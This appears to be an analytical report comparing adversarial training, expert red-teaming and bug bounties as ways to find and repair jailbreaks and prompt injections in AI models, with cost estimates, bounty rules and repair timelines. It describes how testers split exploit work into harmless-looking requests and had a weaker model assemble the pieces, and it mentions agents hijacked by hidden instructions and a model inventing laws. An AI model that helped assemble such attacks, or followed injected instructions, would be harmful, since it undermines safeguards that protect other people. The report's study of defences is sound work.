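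The change also reduced false positives, with Fable 5.1 blocking significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5, though still more than Claude Opus 5. However, the blogger paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's attack tests for this release, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Sending a user to an older model can therefore reduce security as well as ability.

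Anthropic ran an updated version of its automated attacker on both models and found them about equally robust. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and improved the grading, so the new results can't be compared with the 5% from June.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic dismissed one because the model had found and patched a software vulnerability, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as a request for a fix and a test to check it, without revealing the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1.

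Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a second, weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking pieces. In the fourth, which targeted Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

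This tactic is hard to block because each request is acceptable by itself. To stop it, a classifier that sees only one conversation would have to refuse a lot of legitimate programming. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own, which would make these breaks almost useless to an attacker. Anthropic could check this by giving the same testers the same tasks with only a weaker model.

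The other testers had even less success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 with both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two, both from the second group. On 24 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities, Shade got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to write a working exploit. The rules permit both identifying flaws and demonstrating them.

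The September system card includes no bounty results and no UK AISI test of the cyber safeguards, so it can't extend the June comparison between methods. Anthropic's main claim also became weaker. On 30 June it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal and easy to find and use, so a universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to develop and remained confidential might not qualify.

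Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, again with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become much better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. But a classifier also blocks fewer requests when it misses more attacks, so the drop is an improvement only if attacks succeed no more often on Fable 5.2 than they did on Fable 5.1.

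## What each method costs

Some of the burden of finding and repairing weaknesses falls on people outside the developer. Users put up with the false positives, and bounty hunters who find nothing work for free.

| Cost | Adversarial training | Expert red-teaming | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Developer pays for computing and engineers | Developer pays the testers, or taxpayers do if a government institute supplies them | Developer pays for successes, and hunters bear the cost of their failures |
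| Checking them | Developer runs a judge model | Testers and the developer's staff share the work | Developer's staff, or a bounty platform for a fee, read every report |
| Repair | Developer (the training is the repair) | Developer | Developer |
| Running the safeguard | Developer, if the repair adds a classifier | Same | Same |
| False positives | Users | Users | Users |

### Computing for adversarial training

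Training a network consists of many small updates to its weights. An ordinary update takes one gradient pass, in which the computer runs the network on some examples and then works backwards to find how each weight affects the loss. Adversarial training first searches for an attack by adjusting the examples. A search of K steps takes K passes, and updating the weights takes one more, so each update takes roughly K + 1 passes. With the seven-step search that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight passes.

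Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and training with the seven-step search took 5,418, about seven times as long. Their faster method updates the image and the weights together, because one backward pass can produce the gradients for both. They trained on each batch eight times in a row to let the attack build up, and made an eighth as many passes through the dataset. This took 785 minutes. Compared with the seven-step search, the network classified more attacked images correctly (46.8% against 45.8%) but was about one point less accurate on clean images.

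Attacks in real text take far more computing, because the attacker has to try many substitutions at every step. R2D2, which trains language models on such text, is the usual baseline for comparing how much computing methods need. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), finding one attack for R2D2 takes about 128 times as much computing as finding one by adjusting the numbers that represent the tokens, and the whole training takes 299 times as much. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports a smaller saving for a different method, about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2, but it counts computing differently.

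The cheaper training doesn't always protect as well. He and colleagues tested models on a password task with prompts of 12 to 20 tokens, to which the attacker could add ten more. The attack succeeded 88% of the time against standard latent adversarial training and 52% against their own cheaper version. R2D2 was the strongest defence. A developer who expects such attacks may need the more expensive search through text.

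He and colleagues estimate that their entire project took about 800 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Many of the engineers who do such work earn more than that in a week. At the other end of the scale, OpenAI has not said how much it spent on training GPT-Red, but it can spread the cost over every model it later trains against GPT-Red's attacks.

### Running the safeguard, and the requests it blocks

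A retrained model takes no more computing to run than the old one, while a classifier adds computing to every exchange. Anthropic has reduced this overhead to about 1% by using a probe for the first check. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

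False positives can easily become the largest burden. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and each wrongly blocked request wastes two minutes of a user's time. If the safeguards wrongly block 0.05% of requests, the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers, users lose about 170 hours a day. In just over three weeks, that adds up to more than the 3,700 hours people spent attacking Anthropic's demonstration in February 2025. At 5%, Mowshowitz's estimate for Fable 5 at its launch, users would lose nearly 17,000 hours a day, though many of the Fable 5 users who were blocked got a usable answer from the weaker model.

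None of this appears in a red-teaming budget, so a developer can make its testing look cheap by choosing a repair that blocks too much. The cost also depends on the repair, not on who found the weakness, because a bounty report and an expert's report about the same jailbreak may lead to the same classifier.

### What experts cost

Prices for expert red-teaming are much harder to find. OpenAI's system cards give the hours some testers worked but not their pay, and the published accounts of the work with UK AISI and CAISI include no day rates, contract values or staff costs.

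At an assumed $100 an hour, the 380 hours that biology PhDs spent on GPT-5 would have cost about $38,000, or nearly $13,000 for each of the three reports that OpenAI considered practically useful. All 5,000 hours of outside testing would have cost about $500,000. Specialists with rare skills may charge several times this rate, while some testers may accept less because they want early access to a model.

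The developer's own staff also spend time recruiting testers, preparing access and answering questions. The only published figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, researched in the first half of 2023. The external red-teaming and auditing of GPT-4 took 10 to 100 times as much time as a small contest OpenAI ran in late 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT. Staff spent about two days on the contest's criteria and a few more on judging. If that came to five days, the work with outsiders on GPT-4 took between 50 and 500 working days. The range is too wide to budget with, but even the low end is more than two months of one person's time.

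A developer who hires expert red-teamers knows the price in advance. If the experts find no flaws, that result is still useful, because the developer knows how skilled they are and how many hours they searched.

### Fifteen dollars an hour

Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of attacks, or roughly $15 an hour. Four teams received all of the money. Anthropic counts over 10,000 hours when it includes users who passed no level, which brings the average below $5.50 an hour. Its invitation-only bounty in 2024 paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, because Anthropic rewarded partial successes.

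These rates leave out most of what a bounty costs. Anthropic's staff had to write the questions, build the automatic grader and decide which jailbreaks were universal. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, so staff had to fix it and recheck the attempts of people who had stopped one level short. Anthropic also had to pay for the computing behind more than 800,000 chats and for repairing the flaws the bounty exposed.

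If the participants' time was worth $100 an hour, they gave Anthropic $370,000 of work in those 3,700 hours and received $55,000. Many were probably beginners whose time was worth less to Anthropic, and plenty of people enjoy this kind of puzzle. Rethink Priorities notes that users of the bounty platform HackerOne have repeatedly ranked learning new skills above money as a motive, and that fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts have ever earned a cash prize.

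Enjoyment probably won't keep professionals at work for weeks, however. A hunter's expected pay per hour is

p × R / h

where R is the reward, p is the chance of winning it and h is the hours the attempt will take. The one universal jailbreak in the bounty for Anthropic's exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours. Someone who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would need an expected return of $10,000 for that much work. With a reward of $35,000, the chance of success has to be at least 29%. If it is only 5%, the reward would have to be $200,000.

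A fixed reward attracts less effort as the defence improves. Participants spent 1,736 hours on the latest version of the classifiers in that series without finding a universal jailbreak. If one of them had succeeded in the final hour, the top reward would have averaged about $20 an hour across the group. A developer can respond by raising the reward, paying for partial results, or paying an hourly rate, as Anthropic did in its private Fable 5 bounty. If it does none of these, the bounty will cost very little at the point when a lack of findings is hardest to interpret.

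### What software bounties suggest

Software companies have run bounties for much longer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, or $1,160 each, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190, or $3,000 each. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of the vulnerabilities that Google patched in Chrome and 24% of those that Mozilla patched in Firefox. Most recipients received only one reward. According to the researchers, quoted in Network Computing, each programme cost around $500 a day, about as much as one developer on a browser security team.

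Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, found that the average HackerOne programme paid out $230 a day and received 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical, which works out to about $540 per valid report. The yearly total of roughly $84,000 was more than the $65,000 they estimated for hiring one software engineer in London, but less than the cost of two. These figures cover rewards but not the staff who read the reports, so they understate the full cost.

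In the same study, programmes with higher average rewards received hardly any more reports, and differences in reward explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports. Companies with well-defended software may pay more because flaws in it are hard to find, which would hide the effect of the money, so this result doesn't show that raising a jailbreak reward is pointless.

A more basic problem with comparing AI bounties to browser bounties is that a browser has a steady supply of separate flaws, so a skilled hunter can expect some income. A bounty for universal jailbreaks may have one winner or none. Anthropic paid an average of $13,750 to each team that passed all eight levels of its jailbreak challenge in February 2025, about twelve times the average reward for a Chrome flaw. AI findings are also harder to check, because a browser team can usually confirm a flaw by reproducing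 it, while judging an answer about nerve agents takes a chemist or a carefully tested grader.

Cost per report doesn't measure how much harm a report prevents. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which uses data from Firefox and from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, argues that a report's value depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's staff could find and fix it. A company that pays $1,000 for a flaw its staff would have fixed the next week has wasted the money, but $50,000 could be a good price for a jailbreak that criminals were about to find. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely attackers are to find a flaw in an AI model before the company does.

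### Floods of reports written by AI

In 2026 the cost of checking bug reports rose so much that some companies changed or suspended their software bounties. Anyone can now use a language model to look for flaws, then submit whatever it writes within minutes, but the company still needs an engineer to check whether the report is true.

Suppose checking a report takes half an hour and costs $50. At Sophos, about 19% of submissions have earned a reward, so the company would have to check a little over five reports on average, for about $265, to find one worth paying for. If the share fell to 2%, it would have to check 50, for $2,500, which could be more than the reward itself.

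GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, reported a sharp rise in bug bounty submissions with no real security impact, such as those without a working demonstration. It welcomed the use of AI as long as researchers checked the results themselves. Under a new structure that began on 27 July, GitHub (2026) pays the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while members of a permanent invitation-only programme get $1,000 and at least $30,000. Researchers can qualify for that programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a track record may send up to four reports while they establish one. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public rewards fell by at least half at every level.

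Google went further on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software. It explained that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had already complained in March about reports of hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The bounty had offered between $100 and $31,337. Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain and plans an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

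Genuine reports are a problem too when the volunteers who maintain a project don't have time to fix every flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for flaws in open-source software, also paused. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's view that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Companies still fund bounties, though. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even if individual rewards fell.

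Jailbreak bounties have some protection against such floods. A developer can run a submitted prompt on its own model and have a grader score the answer, which costs far less than half an hour of an engineer's time. Anthropic and OpenAI also vet applicants for their private bounties. The protection is weaker for open-ended reports, such as a claim that an agent misbehaved during a long task, because someone has to decide whether the behaviour was wrong. GitHub saves money on part of this work by excluding reports of prompt injection through content that a user chose to give an AI tool, which leaves that risk with the user.

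### A forecast from 2023

Rethink Priorities priced three designs for AI safety bounties when hardly anyone had tried one.

| Design | Prizes and expenses | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs an open contest and a panel judges it | $50,000 | 1.5 months |
| About 20 vetted hunters test a private system for a week | $260,000 | 4 months |
| An outside body rewards demonstrations of dangerous abilities | $500,000 | 4 months |

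The cash estimates have held up well, with Anthropic's $55,000 and $95,000 and Gray Swan's $171,800 all falling within the range. The second design costs $13,000 per hunter, or $325 an hour for a 40-hour week, because it covers travel and assumes that many people win something. That is over 20 times the rate in Anthropic's public challenge, but probably a more realistic price for a specialist's full-time week.

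Rethink Priorities observed that software bounties attract about one participant per $50 of prize money. Anthropic's challenge attracted one user per $4, but only one user per $162 passed a level. Prize money can't explain the $4 figure, since Anthropic didn't offer any until the third day.

The think tank expected nobody to win the third design's largest prizes, worth up to $1 million. A team won the top prize in the February 2025 challenge within a week, but that doesn't refute the think tank's expectation, because the prize was $20,000 and rewarded a jailbreak rather than a newly discovered ability.

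Another forecast was that AI bounties would be less successful than software bounties, mainly because AI's weaknesses are harder to fix. AI bounties have grown. VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* lists a dedicated AI programme that Google launched in 2025 and a Tokyo event that paid over $400,000 for more than 70 reports on AI. But there is still no good way to test the forecast, because no developer has published the share of its repaired jailbreaks that came from bounties. The equivalent figure for browsers made their bounty programmes look worthwhile.

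The time for judging is the weakest part of the estimate. The $50,000 design included two weeks of a researcher's time to set the criteria and assess every entry. OpenAI's feedback contest drew 1,500 entries for $10,000 in credits, about $7 each, but one researcher felt that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from them. Reading 1,500 entries at ten minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, and an open contest in 2026 could receive far more entries.

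## What each method finds, and how fast it answers a new attack

A low price per report is useful only if the reports cover the vulnerabilities that matter. Each method's findings depend largely on how people recognise a successful attack. An automated attacker needs a test that a program can run thousands of times, while experts can use their own judgement. Bounty hunters look for whatever the rules reward. The table compares the methods on six kinds of weakness, based on the cases so far and the bounty rules described below.

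| Weakness | Automated attacks and training | Experts | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks | Training helps most against attacks like those it used | Strong, especially with privileged access | A few found, mostly in private programmes |
| Indirect prompt injection | Strong, because a program can check what the agent did | Strong at combining it with software flaws | Strong if it harms another user |
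| Data leaks | Strong where testers can plant a secret | Strong | Strong, and most policies that mention them accept them |
| Bias | Possible once somebody chooses the comparison | Depends on who takes part | Weak, because few programmes pay for it |
| Harms that need specialist knowledge | Limited by the judge model | Strongest | Possible with vetted hunters and a prepared checklist |
| Misbehaviour nobody provoked | Weak | Weak in short tests | Users may notice it, but few programmes pay |

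Data leaks are the easiest to test for automatically, because testers can plant an invented secret, such as the passport number in the Gemini tests, and a program can check whether it leaked.

Bias is harder to find because it rarely shows in a single reply. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells 60% of men with chest pain to see a doctor urgently, but only 45% of women with the same symptoms. Testers would need about 170 conversations with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. A program can easily run these conversations, but someone first has to think of comparing men with women.

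All three methods start from an attack, so they tend to miss failures that nobody provoked. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) mentions two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a language model had invented. The lawyers weren't attacking the model. To find such failures, a developer has to sample ordinary use or hear from the people affected.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, compared the policies with about 320 reported incidents. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. The policies, however, concentrated on technical problems such as leaked data and stolen models. Part of this mismatch may come from the incident database, which relies on press reports and public submissions and so misses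 attacks that nobody noticed.

### What the bounty rules leave out

Of the 264 vendors surveyed, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often the policies accepted or refused some of these problems.

| Problem | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
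| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The survey's numbers are small. Its 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents three of 11 policies. A vendor may also act on a report even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has no AI rules in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let attackers run their own code.

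The public programmes of four large developers follow the same pattern.

| Programme | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Prompt injection | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks out of scope, with private programmes for some harms | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent to do harm or leak data | Must work at least 50% of the time |
| Google, AI bounty | Out of scope | Out of scope by itself, but attacks that change a victim's account or leak data qualify | Not given |
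| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Out of scope, with a separate reporting route | In scope if it affects somebody other than the attacker | Must work on the latest version |
| Anthropic, public security bounty | Out of scope, with an email address for reports | Not mentioned | Detailed steps and a working demonstration |

OpenAI (2026) opened its programme to the public in March. Google's rules date from October 2025, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the other rules come from Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and Anthropic's policy of May 2026. GitHub also pays for a prompt injection only if it has a concrete security impact, such as exposing another customer's data, and pays nothing for showing alone that hidden text can steer its Copilot assistant.

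Microsoft rates a prompt injection "critical" if it can steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, and "important" if the user has to click. It does not give harmful content a severity rating. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that the company deals immediately with injections that can harm other users, and wants bug hunters to look for the problems with the greatest impact.

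Rewards push hunters the same way. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a safety problem, SecurityWeek reports. It pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical security flaw, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The $50,000 reward for a biological jailbreak is open only to approved applicants.

Some developers offered no bounty for jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, compared seven developers and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. OpenAI announced its biology bounty the same month. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty covering their models' behaviour.

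### The companies' reasons and a critic's reply

OpenAI argues that a model's safety problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google has argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. It considers bounties the wrong format for harmful content and asks people to report such content inside the product.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for rude language, which is seen only by the person who asked for it, but not for weapons, which harm other people. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently agree, since both run private bounties for biological jailbreaks. A better reason not to pay for jailbreaks is that they are hard to fix. A company gains little from buying a thousand rewordings of a jailbreak it can't stop, though it would still gain from the first few if it could use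 them to block the whole class.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the current programmes too narrow. It argues that they should pay for any vulnerability that could cause substantial harm, including a model giving out dangerous information. It also objects to OpenAI's 50% rule, because a terrorist group would need only one success.

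OpenAI applies the rule to hijacked agents, not to questions about weapons, so the terrorist example doesn't quite fit. But the objection also holds for agents. A hidden instruction that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, yet an attacker who gets 1,000 agents to read it can expect about 100 successes. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case.

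The rule does make reports easy to check. If an attack works half the time, ten tries will almost certainly (99.9%) include a success, but if it works 1% of the time, all ten will fail in about 90% of checks. A developer could accept less reliable attacks by asking for a record of several hundred tries and rerunning the attack automatically. This would take more computing time for a long agent task than for a single question, so a lower threshold might suit reports of single-question attacks better.

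According to the forum post, OpenAI's programme had rewarded six reports, and the average recent payout was $250, the minimum. The author thought this was most likely because the products were already robust, but couldn't rule out poor publicity or strict judging because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts. Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, as the author suggests, would help bug hunters and outsiders and have few drawbacks.

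Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as finding a software vulnerability that a public scanner would also find. This sensibly keeps out trivial reports, but it can also exclude a powerful jailbreak because the hunter demonstrated it on an easy example. Anthropic's severity scale has the same problem.

### Paying for patterns at DEF CON

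In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, took part in a bounty that paid for patterns of failure. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Participants had to find "flaws", defined as behaviour that contradicted the model's published documentation.

The documentation made statistical claims. One participant's account of the contest, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One offensive answer doesn't contradict that claim. Two offensive answers to 20 questions don't either, because a model that refuses exactly 95% would give two or more about 26% of the time. Ten in 100 is the same failure rate, but a model that met the claim would give ten or more at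 most about 3% of the time.

Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Many sent single jailbreaks, so the judges offered $50 for each interesting one and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The judges stopped paying the $50 at the end of the first day because participants could produce single jailbreaks in bulk.

McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who was frustrated by this change but later demonstrated systematic ways past WildGuard. The engineer earned $2,350, including two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. They believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 prizes, and they recommend small rewards for single failures, with limits, and larger ones for patterns.

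The participant whose account CSET published won the prize for the best single report after asking OLMo about laws that didn't exist. In one prompt, the participant posed as a lawyer and asked for a summary of a Nevada bill on AI sanitation. OLMo invented a bill number and described what the bill would do. The participant first submitted eight such prompts, but the judges asked for 20 to show that the problem was general. The Allen Institute then added a warning to OLMo's documentation that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional.

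The contest therefore found the kind of failure behind the lawyers' invented cases, which most bounty rules exclude. But a warning doesn't stop the model from inventing laws, and many users never read the documentation. The Allen Institute's more practical finding came from the jailbreak reports. While processing them, the judges discovered that they had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of guaranteeing a refusal.

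Patterns also take longer to judge than single failures. McGregor and colleagues compare assessing each report to a small peer review. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only a known kind of failure and not a systematic one. Talking to the judges in person helped participants improve their evidence. An online programme would need good templates and examples to replace that help.

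### Sending one report to every affected company

An attack on one model often works on others, but the companies that receive reports rarely pass them on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that many researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Someone who found a weakness in several companies' models usually had to fill in a different form for each company.

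Longpre and colleagues built a single open-source form to replace this repeated work. It has six required fields and adds questions based on the type of problem. It can send a standard report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or the reporter can download the report and choose where to send it. CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face worked on the project, and the experts consulted included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

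This could save days or weeks when an attack affects several models, if the recipients read the reports. But every extra recipient of a working universal jailbreak could leak it. A reporter could first send a description without the prompt and share the prompt only with developers whose models the attack affects. Confidentiality agreements, such as the one for OpenAI's biology bounty, may also keep some researchers from using the form.

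### Four delays after an attack becomes possible

A developer's response to a new attack has four delays:

1. Somebody willing to report the attack has to find it.
2. The developer has to receive a report it can reproduce.
3. The developer has to put a repair into the live product.
4. Somebody has to show that the repair also stops variants.

Suppose a spoken trick works on the pharmacy's voice service for 30 days before a customer notices it. The report then takes three days to reach the right engineer and the repair takes four more, so attackers have 37 days to use the trick. Finding it in half the time would cut that by 15 days, while halving the repair time would cut it by two.

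Automated attackers can shorten the first delay for familiar kinds of attack, because a developer can run them on every new version before release. They may never find an unfamiliar kind. Experts can also start before release, and UK AISI found its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, but experts stop looking when their contract ends. A standing bounty can turn up new attacks in the months between contracts, if the attacks are in scope and someone skilled enough is looking.

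The second delay is close to zero for an automated attacker, which records each successful attack as it happens. Experts can be almost as fast if, like the UK and US institutes, they report to the engineers during testing. A bounty usually takes longer because staff have to sort the reports. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days. When it opened a public form for universal jailbreaks in May 2025, it promised to contact successful submitters within seven days. Diagnosing the problem may take even longer.

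The third delay depends more on the kind of repair than on who found the attack. It was one business day for OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT agent and less than three weeks for Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier. Retraining the main model generally takes longer than either kind of repair, because the developer has to check that the model has kept its other abilities. Adversarial training of the main model is therefore better suited to preparing the next version than to responding to an emergency, though training a small classifier can be much quicker.

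Developers publish least about the fourth delay. A repair that stops the reported prompt may be live for months before anyone learns that a variant still works. UK AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards before release. Every Go program trained to resist old attacks was beaten by new ones. Replaying the original attack takes minutes, but it doesn't test whether the repair stops reworded versions.

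### Training on copies of one attack

Rapid-response training aims to shorten the last two delays together. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and blocking the whole class soon after seeing a few of them. The version that worked best goes as follows:

1. The developer observes one or more examples of a jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many similar jailbreaks, using the same strategy for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this "proliferation".
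3. The developer trains a classifier that screens users' messages on the new examples, together with harmless requests.
4. Testers try the updated classifier on jailbreaks it hasn't seen, including variants of the original strategies, and count how many harmless requests it blocks.

After an update based on one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of variants by a factor of more than 15. If 24% of attacks had succeeded before the update, less than 0.1% and 1.6% would succeed after it. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. The quality of the model that wrote the extra jailbreaks and the number it wrote both made a large difference.

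The gap between 240 and 15 matters because real attackers will move on to variants. A 15-fold reduction is still very good for a repair based on single examples. But the benchmark tests a repair against a prepared range of related attacks, and someone who studies the new classifier for a week and designs an attack against it might do much better. Rapid response also can't begin until the developer has noticed an attack, so it doesn't shorten the time before detection. Peng and colleagues list real-time detection of jailbreaks among the problems needing more research.

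Developers have since used the same idea. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could fix jailbreaks by generating similar synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them. Google DeepMind also generated more examples from successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, but this did little to stop its strongest automated attacker from exploiting the calendar function, which the examples had left out. So producing many examples quickly is not enough if they leave out the variations an attacker will try.

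### Why related attacks survive a repair

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples, which may have little to do with the harm. Suppose the pharmacy generates 1,000 plays about forged prescriptions, and 950 of them put each character's name before a line of dialogue. If hardly any of the harmless examples do this, a classifier could catch 95% of the attacks by recognising the layout. It would miss the same forgery written as a letter and block a harmless school play.

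The pharmacy can reduce this problem by adding harmless plays and harmful letters to the training data, so that the classifier can't identify harmful text by its layout alone. It can also leave one format, such as film scripts, out of the training and use it as a test. If the classifier catches far fewer film scripts than plays, it relies too much on features of plays to detect forgery. A good result still covers only the formats that the engineers thought of.

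Trajectory Labs split its attacks on Fable 5.1 into requests that looked harmless. Training the classifier on more examples won't help much against attacks like these. The fix has to be outside the classifier, for example in a system that looks for patterns across an account's requests. This may still fail if the attacker uses several accounts or assembles the pieces with another company's model.

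Combining the methods helps because each can supply something the next one lacks. If a bounty hunter reports the pharmacy's speech trick on Monday, engineers can generate variations that evening and start training a classifier on them. While the new classifier is still in testing, an automated attacker can search for wording that gets past it. Experts with a full description of the repair can then look for a different kind of attack. If they find one, it becomes the starting point for the next round of training.

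A bounty could also pay for attacks on the fix, but current rules often discourage this. Microsoft normally pays nothing for vulnerability patterns it is already working to mitigate broadly. Anthropic has been preparing a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. It still welcomes reports of these bypasses but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix would cover it. These rules avoid paying repeatedly for one underlying problem. But once a fix is live, a company could offer a reward for the first variant that gets past it and a smaller one for each further variant that works in a different way.

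## Experiments that could decide between the methods

We can't rank the three methods from the published results, because the tests differed too much. UK AISI's experts could read the classifiers' scores, while most bounty hunters saw only that something had blocked them. Even the tests of Claude Fable 5 differed in the model under attack, the hours spent and what counted as success. Companies also choose what to publish. If ten developers ran a bounty and only the four without a winner announced the result, the published record would make their models look safe and bounties look useless.

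Two attack success rates may also measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request with their own method and picked the most promising, but took only one answer from the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could explain the gap. On a small Llama 2 model, repeating plain harmful requests 50 times, with no jailbreak, worked for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% in another study, which used a different judge.

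The judge's mistakes can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose half of all attacks really succeed on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it labels 90% of the successes correctly but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it labels 76% of the successes correctly and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%.

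### Equal budgets on one frozen system

The most direct experiment would spend the same amount of money, say $100,000, on each method's attacks against one system, which would stay unchanged until everyone had finished. For the experts, the money would cover fees; for the bounty, prizes and the staff who read the reports; and for the automated attackers, computing and engineers. All three groups would get the same access, description of the safeguards and list of blocked tasks. Graders would score the answers without knowing which group had sent them.

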